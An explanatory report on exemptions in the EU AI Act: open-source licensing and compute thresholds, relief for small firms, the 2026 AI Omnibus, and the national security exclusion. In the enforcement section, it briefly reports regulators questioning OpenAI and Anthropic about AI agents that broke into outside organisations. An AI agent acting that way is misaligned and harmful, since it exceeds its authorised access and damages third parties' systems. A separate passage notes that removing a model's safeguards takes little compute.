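The developer must not charge for the model either. Under the guidelines, a developer is charging if it lets academics use the model free but makes businesses pay, or if it offers the model only on its own website, where users must pay or look at advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer can still publish a model freely and sell optional support or a premium version.

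These rules define "open" more strictly than many companies do. They also give a company that wants the exemption much less reason to write a restrictive licence and call it open-source.

### People who modify open models

Many companies fine-tune open models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. SB 1047 had set its threshold for modified models as a fixed number of operations.

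If the original model took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider when the fine-tuning takes more than about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That much compute would cost roughly $1.3 million on H100s at $2 an hour and half of peak speed. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold falls to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is some 35 times lower. A company may therefore face stricter treatment simply because the original developer kept the figure secret.

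The new provider's duties cover only its own changes. According to the Act's preamble, the provider could add a section to the original documentation, but an exempt developer may never have written any. The exemption also does not pass automatically to the modified model. A company that heavily alters an open model and sells the result under a closed licence has to meet all the ordinary duties for its changes.

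The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for treating the modifier as a provider. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less, so a person who does this and publishes the result usually has no duties as a provider. If the original model has systemic risk, its developer should have considered such changes in its risk assessment, but nobody has to consider them for other models.

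### Six models

The rules give a clear answer for some models and leave others in doubt.

In December 2025 Mistral released **Ministral 3**, a set of three small models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. According to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0*, they use the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with none of the forbidden terms. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest would need about 119 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is implausibly many for a model of its size, so all three are almost certainly exempt. Mistral is based in France and would not have needed an EU representative anyway, so the exemption spares it only the two kinds of documentation.

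**Mistral Large 3**, the flagship of the same release, has 675 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and also has an Apache licence. Training it on about 41 trillion tokens would take 10^25 operations. The number of tokens used is unknown, so its status under the Act is unknown too. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* records "no information" on the training data. The index measures openness and does not judge compliance with the Act, but the Act still requires a training-data summary for models with an open licence.

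Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. First, its licence requires a separate agreement from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Few companies are that big, but the guidelines disqualify licences with any user threshold. Second, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. The smaller Llama 3.1 models don't qualify either, because they have the same licence. This has little effect on Meta for now, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

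Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes its licence as the very permissive MIT licence with one large exception. Any company that sells hosted access to models must get a separate licence from Mistral for all commercial use. The guidelines list separate commercial licences for specific uses among the disqualifying terms, so Large 4 does not appear to qualify. Mistral accurately calls the model "open-weight".

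Its training computation matters more, because that decides whether Mistral has to manage systemic risks. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, reports that training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at its peak:

4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

No developer gets full speed from its chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, and it would fall below 10^25 only if the chips averaged less than a fifth of their peak. An estimate based on tokens is less certain. The model uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a lot of text even for a leading developer. Mistral also gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview,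 which counts towards the total. Large 4 is more likely than not above 10^25, but KIberblick reported when the model was released that a detailed technical report was still to come.

If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral would have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption. KIberblick gives the model a score of 26 on one broad index of ability, compared with 59 for the leading closed model. But Mistral said it had noticed since the preview that Large 4 might make it easier to attack other people's systems. It promised better safeguards over the following months, though people who run their own copies will get them only by installing a newer version. It is unknown whether Mistral has notified the Commission or tried to rebut the presumption.

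The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its large model Kimi K3. According to KIberblick, the licence requires a separate agreement once a company's group revenue reaches $20 million, and very large products must display the model's name. The guidelines rule out user thresholds and payment for "use over a certain scale" but don't mention revenue. A revenue threshold works in much the same way, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. The amount of computation used to train it is unknown. If it isn't exempt, Moonshot needs a representative in the EU and must provide the full documentation.

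**DeepSeek-V3.1.** Another Chinese model, released in August 2025, shows how much a permissive licence can help a foreign developer. It has an MIT licence, and training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, based on 37 billion active parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. It therefore seems to qualify for the exemption, so DeepSeek need not document the model for the authorities, give information to the European firms that build on it, or appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

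DeepSeek may have extra time to meet those duties, because V3.1 is a further-trained version of a model released in December 2024. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, and gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Read literally, that would let a company keep improving an old model for two years before the duties applied in full.

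| Model | Licence qualifies? | Above 10^25 operations? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | Unknown | Only if below |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | More likely than not | No |
| Kimi K3 | Probably not | Unknown | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The guidelines contain no 70-billion-parameter rule for systemic-risk duties. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), says that advanced Chinese models of at least that size have the full duties even if they are open, but DeepSeek-V3.1 has far more parameters in total and is still well below the systemic-risk threshold.

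### Is the exemption an invitation to open-washing?

Keller predicted in 2023 that the exemption would encourage "open-washing", which means calling a product open while withholding what would make it so. A company that disliked paperwork could publish its model's weights under an open licence and disclose less about the model than a closed competitor had to. He also pointed out that the exemption removes requirements that any well-run open-source project should meet anyway. It therefore helps secretive companies more than conscientious projects, which gain little from it.

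Under the guidelines, a company can no longer expect the exemption if its licence contains a user limit or a non-commercial clause. A model with a qualifying licence can still come with very little information about how the developer made and tested it. The Act requires public instructions for use, including the model's abilities and limitations, but an exempt developer doesn't have to prepare its test results for the authorities.

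The strongest argument for the exemption is that open weights allow public scrutiny. Anyone who has the weights can test a model without asking permission, and can keep testing the same version after the developer has moved on. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes EU agencies evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure, which they could not do with a model that existed only on its developer's servers. Outside scrutiny needs only the weights, but the documentation that the exemption waives would make the agencies' work easier, and a rule could require both open weights and documentation.

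Another argument for the exemption is that it helps European firms compete, because they benefit from cheap models that they can run themselves. Huxiu's commentary reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. A foreign developer that earns nothing from European downloads might block them if each release required a representative and a file of documents. Nobody knows how many developers would do so. Large developers already write much of this documentation for their own engineers, and the cost would be tiny compared with that of the training run.

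The burden is more serious for universities and volunteers. A research group that trains a model and gives it away has no sales to pay for compliance staff, and may have no one to keep documents up to date for years after a grant ends. A narrower exemption for non-commercial developers would have helped them without exempting companies. As written, the exemption applies equally to a student project and a company with thousands of chips, as long as both use the right licence and stay below the threshold.

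Mistral's licensing choices suggest that the exemption matters little to a large company. It released Large 3 under a licence that qualified, then ten months later released Large 4 under one that did not, apparently because it wanted hosting companies to pay. Mistral either gave up the exemption for licence fees, if Large 4 was trained with less than 10^25 operations, or had no exemption to lose, if it was trained with more. Either way, avoiding paperwork did not determine the licence. This somewhat eases the concern about open-washing, but it also casts doubt on the claim that companies need the exemption in order to release models openly.

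### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes, remove a model from the market and impose fines. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. By October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

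The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected developers to have already determined whether their models were general-purpose and whether they had systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, which implies that some recipients had only the ordinary duties.

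The most prominent cases concern safety incidents. The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

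No fine, order or public dispute has yet depended on whether a model was really open-source, so nobody can say how strictly the Commission will apply its own licence rules or whether the EU's courts would agree with them.

If the Commission does act against an open model, its strongest power, recall, will be less useful. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would work against a model that runs on its developer's servers, but if the Commission had an open model's official download removed, thousands of copies might remain in use.

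Checking who qualifies may be harder. In an open letter, also described by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power. The open-source exemption adds to the difficulty because it lifts the requirement for technical documentation, where a developer would normally record how much computation it used. That figure determines whether the developer is entitled to the exemption. The AI Office can still demand the figure, but it has to suspect a problem first, and an exempt developer outside Europe has no representative in the EU to receive the request.

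## What relief did smaller companies get in the EU, and why was it extended in 2026?

The open-source exemption depends on a model's licence, regardless of its developer's size. Small companies get help from other parts of the AI Act, most of which concern high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These provisions seldom remove a duty. A ten-person start-up that sells a hiring tool will have to manage its risks, test it and document how it works, just as a multinational will. But the start-up can do some of the paperwork in a simpler form and faces smaller fines.

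### Paperwork, test schemes and fees

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. An SME that sells a high-risk AI system can use a simplified form for its technical documentation. The Commission has to supply the form, and the bodies that certify products must accept it. The form covers the same topics as the full version, so the company saves drafting time but can't omit any of them.

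SMEs also get priority in regulatory sandboxes, according to the European Commission's *Article 62*. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Entry is normally free for SMEs. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Companies of any size get that protection, so priority helps an SME only where places are scarce. Member states now have until August 2027 to open at least one sandbox each, a year longer than the original Act allowed.

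The Act also reduces the fees that SMEs pay for outside certification. Few sellers of hiring or credit software will benefit, because among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may currently need an outside certifier. The reduction matters more to companies that put AI into regulated products such as medical devices.

Originally, only firms with fewer than ten staff could meet parts of the Act's quality management rules in a simplified way. The 2026 amendments extended this option to all SMEs that have no partner or linked companies. Under the same article, these firms must still meet every other requirement.

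### How the fines work

The Act sets each maximum fine as both a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. The figures are €15 million and 3 per cent for breaking the duties on high-risk systems, €35 million and 7 per cent for a banned practice, and €7.5 million and 1 per cent for giving regulators false information.

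Suppose a company with 40 staff and €8 million in annual turnover sells a hiring tool without the required documentation. Under the SME rule, its maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of its turnover, which is €240,000. Without the rule, the maximum would be €15 million, almost two years' turnover. A company with a turnover of €2 billion faces the higher of the two amounts, so its maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €60 million.

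Both companies risk the same share of their turnover. Companies in between risk a larger share, because the fixed sum of €15 million exceeds 3 per cent of any turnover below €500 million.

Developers of general-purpose models get no such relief. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that they always face the higher maximum, which is at least €15 million. The Commission could in theory fine a developer with €10 million in turnover one and a half times that amount, although it must keep its fines proportionate.

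### Who wanted the original relief

The Commission's 2021 proposal included priority access to regulatory sandboxes and reduced fees for small firms, before Parliament and the governments began negotiating. In December 2022 the Council added lower fines for SMEs and proposed to exempt the smallest firms from the quality management rules, but the final Act only simplified those rules for them. The official reason for helping small firms, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 143*, was to "promote and protect innovation".

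This history suggests that the relief was part of the Act's design from the start, rather than a concession made to win votes. It is hard to identify any support it won. France, Germany and Italy, which were nearly able to block the Act in 2023, were arguing about rules for models, which this relief hardly affects. The relief also did not satisfy small developers. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that it told policymakers the high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members.

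### Small mid-caps

A company that outgrows the SME limits loses all of this relief. Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies* describes the Commission's worry that this "cliff-edge" discourages growth. In May 2025 the Commission defined a new category, the small mid-cap, for companies that are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. Nearly 38,000 EU companies qualify. Because only one of the financial limits has to be met, a software firm with 700 staff and €300 million in sales can qualify if its assets are no more than €129 million.

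The AI Omnibus gave small mid-caps some of the relief that SMEs have. The table draws on the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and on the articles of the AI Act that it left unchanged.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, if independent | No |
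| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office opens one | Yes | Yes |
| Free entry to sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Reduced certification fees | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for breaking high-risk duties or giving false information | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fine for banned practices | Yes | No |

The Act already let every provider keep its quality management proportionate to its size, and the amendment only names SMEs and small mid-caps as the main examples.

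The lower fines are the most valuable part of the relief. For a company with 600 staff and €120 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. If the same company sells a banned system, it still faces a fine of up to €35 million, which is about 29 per cent of its turnover.

The EU is adopting a wider definition of a small mid-cap in other laws. Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’* reports that a few governments persuaded the Council to back it in September 2025. In June 2026 Parliament's negotiators provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Omnibus refers to the Commission's narrower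 2025 definition, so a company with 900 staff could count as a small mid-cap under EU financial rules but not under the AI Act.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, after industry complained repeatedly about late technical standards and the cost of compliance, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also wanted to extend SME relief to small mid-caps, and to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training.

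Parliament and the Council kept most of the Commission's proposal. However, they stopped tying the rules' start dates to standards and fixed the start at the Commission's latest possible dates, so the rules can no longer start early. The training duty on companies remains but is weaker, since they must support their staff in learning about AI without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

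The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the negotiators' four-column table of 8 May 2026, shows one change that Parliament won. The Commission had written that the measures for small firms "should be extended to SMCs" (small mid-caps). Parliament added "where appropriate" and a condition about preserving the Act's level of protection. The Council accepted both additions, and the final law withholds about half of the relief from SMCs.

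During the talks, negotiators added a further exemption that allows the Commission to limit particular high-risk duties for AI in regulated products if the law on those products already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases in which this applies. In the negotiating table, the passage explaining the exemption appears only in the draft agreement column, and the other three columns are blank. The negotiators must have settled on this version in private, and the table does not show who asked for it.

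The final law also takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. Manufacturers will instead follow the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028. If it adds them all on time, the change mostly spares manufacturers from following two laws at once.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May, and the governments' ambassadors approved it six days later. Parliament's committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament adopted the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules were due to start.

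### The deepfake bans

Since 2 December 2026, the same law has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

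The bans were probably not simply what Parliament got for agreeing to the delay, since the Council also backed the one on "nudification" apps. That ban was not in the Commission's proposal. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that the Council added it to its own mandate on 13 March, almost two weeks before Parliament voted on its amendments. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement released by the European Parliament.

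Both institutions wanted the ban, so neither had to make concessions to the other to get it. It may still have helped members of Parliament defend a law that postponed other protections, though that is an inference from the two measures appearing together. The approaching deadline probably did more to produce a deal. If the talks had failed, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 without the standards that companies were waiting for, so the delay would probably have passed even without the bans.

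SME relief weakens the penalties for breaking the new bans, because the lower maximum applies even to banned practices. A tiny company that earns €1 million a year from a nudification app faces a fine of at most 7 per cent of its turnover, or €70,000. A small mid-cap that sold the same app would risk €35 million. A €70,000 fine is mild for a business that exists only to sell a banned product, though prosecutors can also bring charges where the conduct is a crime.

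### When a provider judges its own system

Companies of every size can use another exemption, in Article 6(3). The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, and normally treats any system built for them as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

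- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify for the exemption, because the task is narrow and procedural. One that scores applicants by predicted job performance would not, because it profiles them, and a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

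The provider makes this judgment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and show it to a regulator on request. The original Act also required the provider to register the system in a public EU database. Without registration, a regulator might not know that the system existed or that the provider had decided the main rules did not apply.

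The Commission proposed to drop this registration, but Parliament and the Council put it back, as Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports. In the final law they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed from the entry the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider considers it not to be high-risk.

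Losing the summary matters more. The database will still show which condition a company relies on, so outsiders will be able to see that the maker of a hiring tool claims the tool does only "preparatory" work, but not the argument for that claim. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but journalists, researchers and rejected applicants have no such right under this article. Dropping the summary saves companies little work, since they have to write the assessment anyway and could summarise it in a few sentences.

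Nobody has yet needed this exemption to escape a high-risk duty, because neither the duties nor the exemption applies until December 2027.

### Were the changes necessary?

The argument for delay is fairly strong. The high-risk rules use broad terms, such as "appropriate" data governance, and companies were waiting for technical standards to clarify what these mean in practice. The first standard came two months after the original deadline. Many member states were also late in setting up enforcement authorities. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself what is enough, which is hardest for a small firm with no lawyers. ACT says the AI Omnibus addresses several, but not all, of its members' concerns.

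The European Union justified the changes partly by "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Critics can reply that the EU relaxed rules it had never tried. Companies had spent money preparing, but none had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so nobody could measure what those duties cost or what harm they prevented.

Late standards are a reason to postpone the rules, but they don't explain the lower fines for small mid-caps, which will continue after every standard is finished. The argument for those fines is that growing companies should not face a sudden jump in their obligations. That is reasonable, but the new category only moves most of the jump from 250 staff to 750. Evidence from other laws could show whether companies really stay small to avoid such limits. The official text also describes small mid-caps as faster-growing and more digitised than SMEs, which suggests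 that they are better able to comply. Their products can also do as much harm as those of larger companies, since a hiring tool from a company with 600 staff can unfairly reject as many people as one from a company with 6,000.

The delay will also have permanent effects. The high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to put the tool on the market before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market. Most software changes often, so many products will eventually lose this protection, but companies now have a reason to avoid major redesigns.

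The Commission's original plan matched its reasoning better, because the rules could have started early if the standards were ready. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they give everyone the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner. Under either version, the rules could start before the remaining standards are finished. The AI Omnibus directs the Commission to have guidance and other support ready "in due time", but has no provision for what happens if the Commission is late again.

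## What did European governments gain by excluding national security?

Unlike most exemptions in the AI Act, which help companies, Article 2(3) mainly helps governments. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, including its bans. The exemption applies regardless of who operates the system, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is exempt too. The AI Omnibus changed other parts of the article but not this paragraph, as comparing the amended *Article 2* with the 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows.

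### What the clause excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act states that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It excludes any AI system sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. A European army could therefore buy AI analysis from a contractor abroad without either of them having duties under the Act.

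The national security exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, although the research exclusions in the same article mention both. Read literally, this means a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU still has legal duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of its customers.

The word "exclusively" matters because security services and the police often buy the same products. The Act's preamble explains how the Act treats a product that serves both (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

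| Purpose of sale | Actual use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| National security only | National security | No |
| National security only | Policing, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure the system complies |
| National security and policing | Policing | Yes, and the seller must make sure the system complies |
| National security and policing | National security | Not to that use, but the seller's duties remain |
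| Policing only | National security | Not to that use |

If an intelligence service lends its facial recognition software to a city's police for a weekend to look for shoplifters, the police must follow the Act, which bans most real-time facial recognition in public places. But the service can borrow software that the police bought, alter it, and use it for national security without any duties under the Act.

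### How the clause got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for "exclusively" military purposes, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigns for civil liberties. By March 2022, ECNL was proposing its own wording on national security in response to a draft that the governments had produced under Slovenia's presidency of the Council.

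The best evidence of what the governments wanted is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation for the reporting group Investigate Europe. The journalists analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to several people who were at the negotiations. They quote only short extracts, and some of their sources are anonymous, but they give dates and name countries.

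According to the minutes, France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. The word "maintained" suggests that the exclusion was already in the governments' draft, so France may not have proposed it.

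Parliament resisted the national security exclusion. A source in Parliament who took part in the talks told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024), a legal analysis by a University of Amsterdam researcher, dates the final wording to the last stage of the negotiations.

The record shows who asked for the exclusion and who gave way. The Act probably could not have passed without it, because the nine countries have about 43 per cent of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council. None is on record as threatening to vote against the Act over this clause, but France's "at all costs" comes close to such a threat.

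### Exceptions for the police

The governments also won exceptions for police and border authorities, which remain under the Act, unlike security services. Maggiore and colleagues trace several of these exceptions to the ambassadors' meetings in late 2023.

- **Real-time facial recognition.** Police may use it in public places when "strictly necessary" for investigating any of 16 listed crimes. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary had wanted a longer list.
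- **Emotion recognition.** The Act bans it in workplaces and schools but not in policing or border control. Denmark's ambassador argued that a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.
- **Sorting people by politics or religion.** The Act bans systems that infer such traits from people's bodies or faces, but makes an exception for the police. France had asked to keep the ability to search for a violent extremist by, for example, a badge showing a political opinion.
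- **Predictive policing.** Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, called it "an important tool". The final text allows it with human oversight.

Parliament obtained safeguards for police use of high-risk AI systems in the same negotiations. These include a court's authorisation, an entry in an EU database and an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. An official who was at the final talks counted independent authorisation as an achievement, and recalled that negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, after a night of other business. None of the published extracts shows whether Parliament accepted the national security exclusion in exchange for these safeguards.

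The national security exclusion gives a government more than the police exceptions do, because it removes the safeguards along with the bans. But it is narrower than Maggiore and colleagues suggest when they write that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate protests. According to the preamble, a system used for law enforcement or public security falls under the Act. Police who film a march to fine people are enforcing the law, even if their government calls it national security. Governments also cannot loosen the police rules through national law, since member states may be stricter than the Act but not more relaxed, as Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office says in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

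### The governments' case

The governments mainly argue that the EU has no authority to regulate national security, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act's preamble also cites the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that apply to it. For military systems, it says international law is the more suitable framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

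Another argument for the exclusion is practical, because an intelligence service that had to describe its tools to a product regulator might reveal to its targets what it can and cannot do. This concern is real, but it does not require a complete exclusion. The Act already lets police register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and legislators could have designed something similar for security services. Vogiatzoglou points out that the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and security are quite basic, and a security service should want its systems to meet them anyway.

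France also had a commercial interest. In November 2023 its delegation warned the other governments that unless the Act permitted wider use of these technologies, companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

If the treaty already reserves national security to the member states, a clause that repeats this gives them certainty but no new power. The clause goes further only by extending the exclusion to private companies, with the words "regardless of the type of entity". Critics say the EU's highest court had already rejected that extension.

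### The data-retention rulings

In October 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected the French government's argument that national security exempted its data retention law from EU law. The French law made telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications, and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged it. As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself. If a state orders a company to do something in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies to that order even when its purpose is national security.

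The Court also defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Ordinary unrest and serious crime are matters of public security, which EU law can regulate. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two later German cases in which the Court required the threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state could order the general retention of data.

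In 2021 the governments responded by putting almost the same words as Article 2(3) into their draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, a law on confidential communications that was never adopted. The wording then went into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou argues that this wording conflicts with the Court's rulings, which interpret the treaties and so rank above an ordinary regulation.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because the rulings concerned companies that an existing EU law already covered. Parliament and the Council don't have to regulate every firm that supplies an army, and a court can't easily extend a law to firms that legislators deliberately left out. Even Prabu and Wisniak, who work for ECNL and want the exclusion kept narrow, treat it as an open question whether rulings about communications data apply to AI. The Court seems more likely to interpret "national security" and "exclusively"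 strictly than to strike down the clause.

Under a strict reading, governments could not rely on the exclusion for routine crowd control or a constant, general risk of disorder. Other laws also limit what they gain from it. Exempt systems that use personal data first collected by a company or the police must still comply with EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights also apply, which is one reason Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted by Maggiore and colleagues, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect.

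The market may limit the exclusion further. Few security services can build advanced AI without commercial suppliers, and a supplier that also wants police customers has to make its product comply. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the exclusion may be more of "a power play" than something governments use. This is plausible for ordinary products, but less so for systems that a large contractor builds for a single agency. An agency can also alter a compliant product after buying it.

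All these limits depend on someone finding out what a security service is doing. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain.

### Hungary's facial recognition law

Hungary was among the countries that supported France's position on national security. It later became the first serious test of the Act's limits on facial recognition, although its government did not use the exclusion.

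On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, passed a law in less than 24 hours that in effect banned Pride marches. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The law also let police use automated facial recognition for every petty offence. Previously they could use it only for crimes and petty offences punishable by jail, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026). An appeal did not suspend the fine, which the tax authority would collect after 30 days.

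*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025), a legal analysis by four civil liberties groups, describes how the groups believed Hungary's facial recognition system worked. Police film a march, take still images from the footage and send an image of a face to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The institute's software converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The software returns the five closest matches, and an officer decides which, if any, is the suspect. The groups inferred much of this from the legislation and had asked the police to confirm it.

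Whether this was legal depended largely on timing. The AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions, such as searching for victims or preventing an imminent threat. A European Commission spokesperson said legality depended on whether police used the technology in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Act's definition of real time includes short delays, and the Commission's guidelines treat identification as real time unless the person has probably left the scene. Simon and colleagues argued that police with a direct connection to the institute could identify marchers within moments, which would break the ban. If the police had waited a week before checking the images, the ban would not have applied, and the high-risk rules for such delayed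 use do not start until December 2027.

Claiming national security would probably not have helped Hungary. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the plan would be illegal even if Hungary described a Pride march as a terrorist threat, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The government had justified the law as child protection, and fining people for a petty offence is law enforcement. Prabu and Wisniak report that Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion by February 2026.

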